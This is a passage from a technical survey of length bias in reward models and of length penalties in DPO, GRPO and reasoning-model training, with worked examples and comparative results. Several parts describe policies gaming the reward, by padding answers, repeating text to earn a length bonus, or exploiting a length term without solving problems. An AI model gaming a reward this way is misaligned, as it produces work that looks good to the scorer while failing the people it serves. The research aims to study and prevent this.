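FiMi-RM had the lowest overall accuracy but produced the best policy, so a developer choosing a reward model by accuracy alone would have picked a different one. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a bias towards length raises overall accuracy. With Gemma 2 9B, FiMi-RM again produced the best policy after DPO, by a smaller margin, although ODIN had the highest overall accuracy.

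Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's real preferences may depend on length. If fuller answers in the training data really were better, the correlation term would remove some of the reward they deserved. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, a 2025 paper, also trains the reward model to rely less on length. The resulting policy had the best length-controlled win rate among the methods compared, but not the best ordinary win rate.

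### Teaching the reward model what length the user wanted

A reward model that ignores length also cannot judge whether an answer has the length a user asked for. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reward models did no better than chance at judging answers to such requests, even though their scores rose strongly with length. In general, the prompt had little effect on which answer these models preferred. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated one, the models still preferred the same answer in more than 85% of cases.

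Their method, Rc-BT, keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. Suppose people preferred a 180-word explanation of the timetable to a 90-word one. Adding "in 100 words or less" to the question gives a prompt $x_1$ that the preferred answer violates, so that answer should score lower with $x_1$ than with the original prompt $x$. The rejected answer satisfies the same limit, so it should score higher with the limit than without it. With $x_2$ for the prompt used with the rejected answer, the added loss is

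$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. Each comparison uses the same answer twice, so its length alone can't decide the result. The reward model has to compare the length with the request. Training also includes the original comparisons, from which the model learns about quality.

Both parts of the loss are necessary. With only the first, the training examples include length limits only where they should lower the score, so the reward model learns to lower the score whenever a limit appears. With only the second, it learns the opposite. Either way, accuracy fell to roughly that of an ordinary reward model.

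To test for length bias, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, so that the better answer was shorter in one version and longer in the other. A model that always chose the longer answer would score 50%. Across six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models scored 54 to 61%, ODIN 56 to 68%, and their new reward models 70 to 73%. A small policy trained with PPO using the 7-billion-parameter version of the new reward model wrote answers averaging 277 tokens, compared with 597 under the ordinary reward model, and won more comparisons.

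Cai and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise length explicitly helps a model stop confusing it with quality. Their results fit this explanation, but no experiment tests it separately. The method needs no outside language model to write the additional examples, but it roughly doubles the number of training examples.

Results for ODIN vary between these papers. It usually improved on the ordinary reward model in the experiments by Cai and Zhao, but in Kim's it produced a policy with a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, below the 17.0% of the model before reinforcement learning. Each group did its own training of ODIN, as a baseline for its own method. No group compared counterfactual pairs, Rc-BT and FiMi-RM with one another, so it is still unclear which works best.

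### Correcting a score after the reward model has produced it

Some developers can't retrain the reward model, but they can still adjust its scores. The simplest adjustment subtracts a fixed amount, $\alpha$, for each token:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha\,\text{len}(y).$$

Suppose a short answer scores 2.0 at 200 tokens and a padded one scores 2.3 at 500. Subtracting 0.002 per token leaves 1.6 for the short answer and 1.3 for the padded one, so the short answer now ranks higher. The padded answer led by 0.3 points and had 300 extra tokens, so any penalty above 0.001 per token would reverse the order.

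Suppose a third answer also has 500 tokens but uses them to explain the symbols on the timetable, and the reward model gives it 3.0. With a penalty of 0.002 per token, it scores 2.0 and still ranks above the short answer. At 0.004, it scores only 1.0 and falls below the short answer, which scores 1.2, even though its extra length was useful. In this example, only coefficients between 0.001 and about 0.0033 rank all three answers correctly.

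A length penalty deducts the same amount from a padded answer as from an equally long answer with more useful content, so it works only if the reward model already scores the useful content higher. The right coefficient depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. A one-point deduction is large if scores usually differ by two points and small if they usually differ by twenty.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a penalty of 0.001 per character on many reward models. The penalty helped most of them, but when the scores were used to rank chatbots, it did not improve one reward model and made another worse. The paper proposes estimating the length bias from the scores. For each length, a local regression fits a line through the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. The correction subtracts the fitted score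 from the actual one.

Suppose responses of about 200 tokens average 1.5 points, and those of about 500 tokens average 2.1. Subtracting these averages leaves the short answer with 0.5 points, the padded one with 0.2 and the fuller one with 0.9. The developer doesn't have to choose a penalty per token, and the correction can follow a curve like the one Zhao and colleagues found. It can also raise the scores of long answers if a reward model penalises them, as some newer ones do in mathematics.

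Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the correlation between length and score had an average strength of 0.29 before correction, 0.21 with the fixed penalty and 0.02 with the regression. Combining the penalty and the regression raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored responses were enough for a useful estimate.

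Huang and colleagues then used corrected scores to choose pairs for DPO. The regression raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with the original scores. The fixed penalty also did well in this experiment, so it is a reasonable first method to try for a developer who can test several coefficients.

The regression assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If the long answers in a batch are better because they contain more information, the regression subtracts part of that advantage too. Before using it, a developer should check whether the corrected reward still ranks a fuller answer above a padded one of the same length.

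DPO's implicit reward needs a similar correction when developers use it to label new pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) has a trained model score its own responses by how much more likely training has made them. This score can grow with length even without a preference for long answers. In the uncorrected pairs, the winning response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing one. After subtracting a length term with a coefficient of 0.023, it was on average 21 characters shorter.

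A developer can tune a coefficient this way before any further training by checking the pairs it would produce. The whole distribution of length differences matters, because an average near zero could still hide large differences in both directions. Here the differences also became more evenly distributed, much like those in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that the paper treats as a high-quality reference.

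### Putting length into the DPO objective

R-DPO, the regularised version of DPO that Park and colleagues introduced, charges for length during training. It replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\right).$$

Solving this for the reward gives

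$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha|y|+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

The last term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, as it does in ordinary DPO. What remains is the R-DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right).$$

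Despite its plus sign, the length term discourages long answers. When the preferred answer is longer, the term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, R-DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

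R-DPO has not consistently shortened answers in practice. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) used it in repeated rounds of DPO, where it reduced the average answer length only from 1,709 to 1,613. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced the average even less, to 1,689. Cai and colleagues applied R-DPO with its recommended settings to four models. Answers became shorter for the two models that had already had instruction training but longer for the two base models, in one case going from 517 tokens to 583. R-DPO's answers still won more comparisons than ordinary DPO's for all four models, though the gain was negligible for one.

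These results show that a coefficient taken from another project may not control length. A larger $\alpha$ might still have a larger effect, since Cai and colleagues didn't tune it for each model.

Cai and colleagues also adapted their method to DPO. They tested it on the base model whose answers R-DPO had lengthened to 583 tokens. With their version, the answers averaged 208 tokens and won 45% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 40% for R-DPO, though their version trained on about twice as many pairs.

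SimPO, another variant of DPO, doesn't charge for length. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, SimPO drops the reference model, normalises for length and requires the preferred answer to win by a set margin. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin. Instead of adding up terms for every token, as DPO does, SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, which doesn't grow just because an answer has more tokens.

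But padding can still raise this average. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1 per token. Adding 100 tokens of predictable restatement, averaging −0.2, raises the overall average to −0.6. Dividing by length also shrinks the gradient on each token of a long rejected answer, much as it does in GRPO's original loss.

R-DPO and SimPO therefore address different problems. R-DPO can offset a preference for length in the comparisons by applying a length penalty, whose size the developer sets. SimPO removes the effect of summing over tokens, but it can still learn a preference for length if people consistently chose longer answers for their length.

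### Length control in reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks

Methods such as GRPO compare several rollouts for the same prompt, so adding a length bonus to one rollout's reward changes the advantages of all the others. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.55, so without dividing by the standard deviation the advantages are +0.05, +0.03, −0.03 and −0.05. If the third answer is the shortest and gets a bonus of 0.16, the mean rises to 0.59. The third answer's advantage becomes +0.09 and the second's becomes −0.01, so training now discourages an answer of above-average quality whose own reward hasn't changed.

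Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often adjusting for length changes the sign of an advantage in GR³, an earlier method that divides each reward by an amount that grows with the response's length. With graded quality scores, 11.7% of advantages changed sign. When they converted the scores for the same responses to pass or fail, only 0.3% did. Graded scores are often close together, so a small adjustment for length can outweigh a difference in quality.

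Their alternative, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), calculates the advantages from quality alone and only then considers length. It adds a bonus to an answer only if the answer's advantage is already positive and it is shorter than the average positive-advantage answer:

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda_g h_i.$$

Here $h_i$ rises from 0 for an answer of average length to 1 for an answer at least 50% shorter. Every other answer keeps its original advantage, so no advantage can change sign.

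The strength $\lambda_g$ depends on the scores in each group. In the main experiments it was between 0.3 and 0.6 times the gap between the best score and the 25th percentile. It is near the top of that range when the positive-advantage answers are about equally good and falls as their scores differ more. Suppose the two best answers in the example have 600 and 300 tokens. Their average length is 450, so the shorter one is a third below average and $h_i$ is about 0.67. With $\lambda_g$ at about 0.045, its advantage rises from 0.03 to 0.06, slightly above the longer answer's 0.05. The longer answer would have stayed ahead if the difference in quality had been larger.

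Weng and colleagues trained two models on 13,000 open-ended prompts and tested them on instruction following, difficult user requests and creative writing. They compared QGLAS with GR³ and with GRLC, a method from NVIDIA that adds a reward bonus for relative shortness. The table gives the average score and length on the three tests. The last column shows how much of the gain from quality-only training each method kept.

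| Model | Training | Score | Tokens | Quality gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None added | 20.5 | 3,792 | – |
| | Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 100% |
| | GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| | GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| | QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 102.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None added | 43.0 | 6,571 | – |
| | Quality only | 60.3 | 7,199 | 100% |
| | GR³ | 55.1 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| | GRLC | 54.8 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
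| | QGLAS | 60.0 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

QGLAS outperformed the two methods it was compared with in all three training runs on Qwen3-4B, but Weng and colleagues trained each GLM configuration only once. QGLAS also lost quality at stronger settings, keeping 74% of the gain when it shortened Qwen's responses by 46%.

Changes in the sign of advantages explain part of the difference between the methods. When Weng and colleagues zeroed the advantages whose sign GR³ had reversed, GR³ kept 86.8% of the gain instead of 75.5%. Adjusting the strength to each group also matters, since QGLAS kept only 82% with a fixed strength.

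QGLAS does not correct errors in the quality reward. Training GLM on quality alone lowered its instruction-following score from 53.0 to 40.1, and training it with QGLAS lowered the score to 39.0. If a reward model scores a padded answer above average and a concise one below average, QGLAS corrects neither score. It can limit length when the reward is reasonably good, but a strongly biased reward model needs to be corrected first.

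### Choosing a correction

Before choosing a correction, a developer should measure the reward model's length bias by having it score short, padded and fuller answers to the same prompts. If the model already ranks them sensibly, a correction could do more harm than good.

A developer who can see only the scores can use local regression. For one who can retrain the reward model but has only the original comparisons, FiMi-RM is worth trying first, because its published results are better than ODIN's and it doesn't assume that the bias changes linearly with length. Counterfactual pairs make more sense when there is money for rewriting and someone can check a sample of the rewrites for lost content. They also suit datasets in which the longer answer nearly always wins, since these contain few examples of good short answers.

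A developer with a fixed set of preference pairs and no reward model can choose between versions of DPO. R-DPO is the more direct remedy when preferred answers are consistently longer, provided the developer tests several coefficients. For reinforcement learning with graded scores, QGLAS has better evidence than adding length to the reward. With any method, the policy may replace length with another feature that the reward model scores highly, such as bold headings, so this is worth checking.

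The choice of method can depend on whether users ask for particular lengths. A fixed length penalty lowers the reward for a 1,000-word essay even when the user asked for one, and a reward model that ignores length can't detect whether an answer met a 100-word limit. Rc-BT is designed for such requests, and Cai and colleagues present it for both reward models and DPO. If the limit is an exact number, a program can count the words and the reward model can score only the content.

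## How to design a length penalty for reasoning models

A length penalty reduces the reward for extra reasoning, which a correctness reward alone does not penalize. The developer has to choose which responses to penalize, what length to measure them against, how large the penalty should be, and when in training to introduce it. The result also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, for example, compares responses within a group, which can make a penalty act quite differently from what its formula suggests.

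### How a penalty changes the advantages

One of the simplest penalties gives a correct answer 1 − 0.0001 × tokens and a wrong answer 0. Suppose a group of four rollouts contains correct answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens and two wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.4375, and the advantages before scaling are:

| Response | Reward | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
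| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.95 | +0.5 | +0.5125 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.80 | +0.5 | +0.3625 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4375 |

Training still reinforces the long answer, but less than the short one. That seems right for a problem the model solves only half the time.

Now suppose all four answers are correct, with 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. The rewards are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, so the advantages before scaling range only from +0.075 to −0.075. GRPO then divides them by the rewards' standard deviation, about 0.056, which gives +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty coefficient ten times smaller would give the same four advantages, as with the tiny length bonus in the earlier example of eight correct rollouts.

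In the group with two wrong answers, the standard deviation is about 0.44 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.99. GRPO therefore discourages a correct 2,000-token answer to the easy problem more strongly than a wrong answer to the harder one.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, blame the failures of simple penalties on two faults. They call one of them dilution of the length baseline. If a share $p$ of the rollouts is correct, the correct ones average $\bar\ell$ tokens and each token costs $\gamma$, then a correct answer of length $\ell$ has an unscaled advantage of

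$$(1-p)-\gamma\,(\ell-p\,\bar\ell).$$

In the group where half the answers are correct, the correct answers average 1,250 tokens, but the wrong answers count as zeros and lower the average to 625. The penalty on the 2,000-token answer therefore covers 1,375 excess tokens instead of 750.

Dilution subtracts the same 0.0625 from both correct answers, so it weakens the preference for right answers over wrong ones without changing the preference for the short correct answer over the long one. Dividing by the standard deviation almost undoes this, since the two correct answers then average +0.99, compared with +1 without a penalty. Dilution should therefore matter mostly for algorithms that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO.

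The other fault is that the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. Peng and colleagues argue that a constant coefficient is too harsh on hard problems, whose solutions need more tokens, and too lenient on easy ones. Their claim about easy problems holds for the all-correct group before scaling, because its advantages are very small, but scaling makes the penalty strongest in that group.

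Their own results fit the scaled version better. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using GRPO with a linear penalty. On GSM8K, the easiest of their four tests, responses shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421 and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025, the hardest, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%.

### Which responses to penalise

Penalizing every response for its length, the most direct approach, teaches the model to give up sooner on problems it can't yet solve, though it seems to save the most tokens because wrong answers are often the longest. If all four rollouts on a problem are wrong, with the same four lengths as before, any per-token penalty gives the shortest an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34. When the penalty applies only to correct answers, all four rewards are zero and the group causes no update.

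The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, chose a compromise. It compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$s=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}.$$

A correct answer receives $s$, and a wrong one receives $s$ or 0, whichever is lower. The developer multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. With lengths of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, correct answers would receive +0.5, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.5 before weighting, while wrong ones would receive 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. A wrong answer can't earn a bonus for being short, but when every answer in a group is wrong, the shorter half still scores higher than the longer half.

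Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, charge correct answers only. A wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are now the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths for that prompt, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets 0.90, one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.85, and no correct answer can get less than 0.80. The sigmoid function keeps even an extremely long correct answer above every wrong one.

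After only 100 steps of this training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave responses that were about 50% shorter on GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% shorter on MATH with accuracy one percentage point lower, and 16% shorter on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy. The model shortened its reasoning most on the easiest problems, even though the reward had no explicit measure of difficulty.

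Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested whether penalizing wrong answers for their length is dangerous. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a brevity bonus for correct answers, and in some runs added a length penalty for wrong ones. All three runs with the penalty collapsed, meaning that responses became very short and accuracy fell far below its peak. This happened even when the penalty was thirty times weaker than the bonus. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed.

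They attribute the collapse to groups in which every answer is wrong, where the standard deviation cancels the coefficient, as in the example above. The problem in these groups is that a difference of five tokens moves the policy as strongly as a difference of five thousand, because their formula for two wrong answers gives an advantage of size 1 however close the lengths are. This contradicts their claim that the advantages diverge when the lengths are nearly equal.

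The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the five runs stayed stable, and if the added term had no effect, there would still be a 40% chance that the stable run was one of the two without it. The published formula for the other three runs also conflicts with the explanation, which requires longer wrong answers to lose more. The formula deducts $0.1(1-\ell/L)$ from a wrong answer, where $\ell$ is its length and $L$ is the maximum length, so longer wrong answers lose less. However, Lee and colleagues report the same pattern across a wider set of 11 rewards, including one that simply deducts for the length of every response.

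Other experiments give some support. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) report that training collapsed under the Kimi k1.5 penalty. They attribute the collapse to an added length term that the model can exploit without solving the problem. On balance, penalizing length only in correct answers is the safer default, particularly when many training problems are too hard for the model. The stable run is not enough to show that its reward is safe, because the other run with the same reward collapsed.

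### Against what length to measure

A fixed limit is the easiest standard to apply. In the DAPO recipe described earlier, a response pays nothing until it comes within a margin $C$ of a limit $T$, after which the penalty grows to a full point:

$$S(\ell)=\begin{cases}0, & \ell\le T-C\\[2pt] -\dfrac{\ell-(T-C)}{C}, & T-C<\ell\le T\\[2pt] -1, & \ell>T.\end{cases}$$

With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a margin of 4,000, a 10,000-token response receives no penalty and a 14,000-token response receives a penalty of 0.5. This discourages responses that approach or exceed the limit. It does not discourage ordinary padding, because a 500-token answer and a 10,000-token answer both receive no penalty.

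A tighter limit does push ordinary responses to be shorter, but it applies equally to problems that need very different amounts of reasoning. Li and colleagues compared plain GRPO with training that gave no credit for correct answers over 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. On MATH-500, the limits made little difference: scores were 86.5% and 87.6%, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO. On AIME 2024, the limits lowered the score from 41.0% to 32.5% and 34.8%.

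L1, a 2025 method, lets the user choose the output length by training the model to follow a token count requested in the prompt. One version, L1-Exact, subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to $|\ell-\ell_T|$, where $\ell$ is the output length and $\ell_T$ is the requested length, so an output that is too short is penalized as much as one that is too long by the same amount. Another version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a maximum.

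*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions with other penalties on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and averages accuracy and length over four mathematics tests. ThinkPrune withholds the reward from answers over a limit and lowers the limit in stages. The paper's own method, also called LACONIC, adjusts its coefficient during training.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens on MATH | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
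|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.1% | 5,176 | 3,019 | 8,140 |
| GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 | 1,767 | 6,122 |
| L1-Exact | 44.6% | 3,904 | 3,734 | 4,138 |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | 1,912 | 2,979 |
| Arora and Zanette | 47.2% | 3,277 | 1,585 | 6,440 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 | 1,802 | 4,598 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 1,556 | 3,976 |

L1-Exact does badly in this comparison because it keeps closely to the requested length. It wrote nearly 4,000 tokens on both tests, which lengthened the answers to the easier problems and halved those to the harder ones. L1 is meant to let users choose the length, which the comparison doesn't test. A user can request a larger budget for a hard problem, but someone has to know in advance that it is hard.

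A length penalty can compare each response with a group of responses sampled for the same problem, which doesn't require knowing in advance how long a solution should be. If correct solutions to a problem average 6,000 tokens, a 5,000-token solution counts as short, although it would be very long for a problem that others solve in 500. The Kimi Team compares each response's length with the shortest and longest in the group, and Arora and Zanette compare it with the mean length of the correct responses.

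Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, use the median length of the correct answers, $b$, as the budget. A correct answer shorter than $b$ gets a reward of

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \cos\frac{\pi\ell}{2b}+0.8\right),$$

and every other response gets 0. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a smooth penalty, but it is nearly a threshold. The reward stays at 1 until a response reaches about 87% of the median, falls towards 0.8 at the median, and then drops to zero.

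At least half of the correct answers therefore get the same reward as wrong ones. In the all-correct group, the median length is 1,250 tokens, so the 1,500- and 2,000-token answers get nothing. If only one rollout in a group is correct, its length is the median, so it also gets nothing. The model then learns nothing from its rare successes on the hardest problems.

The method nevertheless worked in short training runs. Qwen3.5-9B's responses became 46% shorter across five tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, while average accuracy went from 82.82% to 82.80%. A 122-billion-parameter model's responses became 19% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 0.10 points. The best trade-off came after 16 to 24 training steps. The budget keeps tightening because the median falls whenever the model gets more concise, so the developer has to decide when to stop training.

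A response can also contain both useful and useless reasoning. SWAP, introduced in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li et al., 2026), gives more of the length penalty to the steps that help less. A response whose length $\ell$ exceeds the target $\ell_T$, the median length of correct responses, receives a total penalty of $\lambda(\ell-\ell_T)/\ell_T$. To divide this penalty, SWAP measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer after each step. A step that raised the log-probability of the correct answer by $g$ receives a share proportional to $\exp(-g/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the shares are.

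Suppose a response has two steps and a total penalty of 0.5. One step raised the log-probability by 1 and the other didn't change it. With $\tau = 1$, the useful step gets a penalty of 0.13 and the other gets 0.37. The policy can then learn which text to remove, whereas an ordinary penalty applies equally to every token of the response.

On five mathematics tests, SWAP cut the average length of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 8,283 tokens to 4,072, and accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. A model trained with another method, Laser-D, scored 66.7% with 4,573 tokens, so most of the accuracy gain is not specific to penalizing length step by step. SWAP's measure may also undervalue a step that checks and confirms an answer, because the model already gave that answer a high probability.

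### How strongly to penalise

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the strength of a length penalty only if the training algorithm preserves the coefficient's size. Arora and Zanette presented $\alpha$ as a way to produce models with different trade-offs. This works because their algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues tested the same kind of penalty with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.2 over 800 steps. The larger coefficient reduced the average length on MATH-500 only from 1,349 tokens to 1,265, and responses on AIME 2024 were longer with it. This is roughly what we would expect if scaling had cancelled most of the difference. A developer using GRPO should therefore either remove the division or calculate the advantages for length and correctness separately.

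Peng and colleagues do the latter in a method called DDCA. For a correct answer, the total advantage is

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{acc}}-\beta\,p\left(s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j\right).$$

Here $\beta$ controls the strength of the length penalty, not the KL term, $n$ is the number of correct answers, and $s_i$ is the sigmoid of the standardised length of correct answer $i$. The sum covers only the other correct answers. Wrong answers have no length term, which prevents dilution, and the factor $p$ weakens the penalty on problems the model rarely solves.

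The length terms of the 500- and 2,000-token answers differ by 0.46β in the half-right group and by 0.78β in the all-correct group. The easy problem produces more pressure towards brevity, but β no longer cancels, so the developer can use it to control the size of that pressure.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, DDCA averaged 68.5% accuracy and 4,908 tokens on four tests. Training for correctness alone gave 68.1% and 6,061 tokens, while GRPO with the linear penalty gave 64.6% and 4,747. Besides using a different penalty, DDCA doesn't divide the total advantage by the rewards' standard deviation as GRPO does, and that change may account for some of its higher accuracy over GRPO with the linear penalty.

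Several other methods judge a problem's difficulty by the share of correct rollouts. *APR* (2026) lists the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) and Laser among them. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) adds the same idea to a penalty on responses near the length limit. It multiplies the penalty on a correct response by $p^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the share of correct rollouts and $\gamma \ge 0$. If $\gamma$ is 1, a correct answer to a problem the model solves a quarter of the time receives a quarter of the usual penalty. A wrong answer receives a fixed fraction of the usual penalty. A response that reaches the limit unfinished always receives the full penalty, so reaching the limit doesn't avoid it.

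The share of correct rollouts is a noisy measure in small groups. If a model solves a problem half the time, about one in eight groups of four rollouts will be all correct or all wrong. The share also measures how hard the problem is for the model, which may not match how many tokens a solution takes. For example, a trick question may have a low solve rate but a three-line solution.

**A coefficient that adjusts itself.** LACONIC sets an average token budget, $B$, and searches for the coefficient that meets it. Each response gets

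$$r-\lambda\max\!\left(\frac{\ell-B}{B},0\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward for correctness. After each batch, with average length $\bar L$, the algorithm changes $\lambda$ to

$$\lambda+\eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\right),$$

and keeps the result between zero and a ceiling. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. A batch averaging 3,000 tokens raises $\lambda$ by 0.05, and one averaging 1,600 lowers it by 0.02. If the model stays below its budget, $\lambda$ falls to zero and training returns to ordinary GRPO.

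The maximum in the reward formula ensures that a response within the budget gains nothing by becoming shorter. When Liu and colleagues let the penalty fall below zero for short responses, the policy moved towards extremely short answers. If $\lambda$ is at most $B/(\ell_{\max}-B)$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest response that training allows, even the longest correct answer scores no lower than a short wrong one. With the paper's budget of 2,000 tokens and maximum length of about 4,000, this limit on $\lambda$ is about 1.

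LACONIC had the best accuracy of the trained models in the table and used 52% fewer tokens than the original model. Plain GRPO alone cut tokens by 33%, presumably because of the 4,000-token maximum, so the self-adjusting penalty accounts for only part of the reduction. Liu and colleagues also prove, under idealised conditions, that clipping the penalty lowers the reward by at most $B/\ell_{\max}$. With these settings, that bound is about 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

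In LACONIC, the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ affects training less than its update rule suggests, because the method keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When all the rollouts in a group are correct and some exceed the length budget, any $\lambda$ above zero produces the same advantages. The size of $\lambda$ still matters when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

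A developer can instead adjust the penalty coefficient based on accuracy. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) strengthens the penalty while accuracy is above a reference value and weakens it when accuracy falls below that value. In its experiments, a reference of 0.7 was too high, so the penalty soon fell to zero and responses stayed long. A reference of 0.5 was too low, and the penalty grew until the model collapsed. The paper suggests a step size that can bring the coefficient to zero within about ten steps of a drop in accuracy. Lee and colleagues use a similar control and a length budget that follows a moving average of correct answers.

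**Multiplying instead of subtracting.** GR³, the method of Li, Lou and colleagues that served earlier as a comparison for QGLAS, multiplies the task reward $R$ by a length factor:

$$\hat R=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of all responses in the group. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a response half the average length keeps 80% of its reward, and one twice the average length keeps 50%. A wrong answer gets zero reward at any length, so the factor has no effect on it.

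GR³'s advantage over subtracting a length penalty is clearest when rewards are graded. Suppose a poor response scores 0.2 at half the average length and a good one scores 0.9 at twice the average. Subtracting 0.5 × the relative length gives the poor response −0.05 and the good one −0.10, so the poor response ranks higher. Under GR³ they score 0.16 and 0.45, so the good response ranks higher.

After 800 training steps, GR³ scored 44.0% on AIME 2024 with 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 for plain GRPO. On MATH-500 it scored 88.7% with 2,405 tokens, compared with 87.2% and 5,788. However, multiplication doesn't remove the problem with all-correct groups. For the four correct answers in the worked example, the 2,000-token answer gets an advantage of −1.22 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and −1.32 when it is 0.05. Li and colleagues calibrate $\alpha$ so that typical high-quality responses keep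 a positive advantage, but advantages in a group average zero, so some correct answers in an all-correct group with varied lengths must still have a negative advantage.

### When to begin

The Kimi Team found in preliminary experiments that a length penalty could slow the early phase of training. The team therefore trained without one at first, then applied a constant penalty for the rest of training. This way, the model could learn to solve problems before it was penalized for long responses.

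*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for delaying the length penalty. If accuracy rises with length but with diminishing returns, a penalty of $\lambda$ per token makes the model stop where one more token adds exactly $\lambda$ to accuracy. For example, if accuracy follows $0.8(1-e^{-\ell/1000})$ and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, reward is highest at about 2,080 tokens, where accuracy is 70%, although longer reasoning could approach 80%. The paper proposes rewarding length until accuracy stabilises and penalising it only afterwards.

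The argument shows that a penalty has a drawback, but not that delaying the penalty avoids it. A model that trains long enough under the later penalty will end at the same 2,080 tokens. Waiting helps if the early phase teaches the model better methods, which would raise the whole curve, or if training stops before the penalty has had its full effect. The proposed bonus is also risky, because the cosine reward described earlier led a model to repeat itself to earn the reward for length, so starting with no length term is more cautious.

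A lazy penalty stays at zero until some condition is met, so the developer doesn't have to choose when in training to start it. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) bases the condition on accuracy within each group of rollouts for a problem. The length penalty is zero below a threshold and grows with the share of correct answers above it. With a threshold of 75% and eight rollouts, a problem with five correct answers would have no length penalty, while one with seven would have some.

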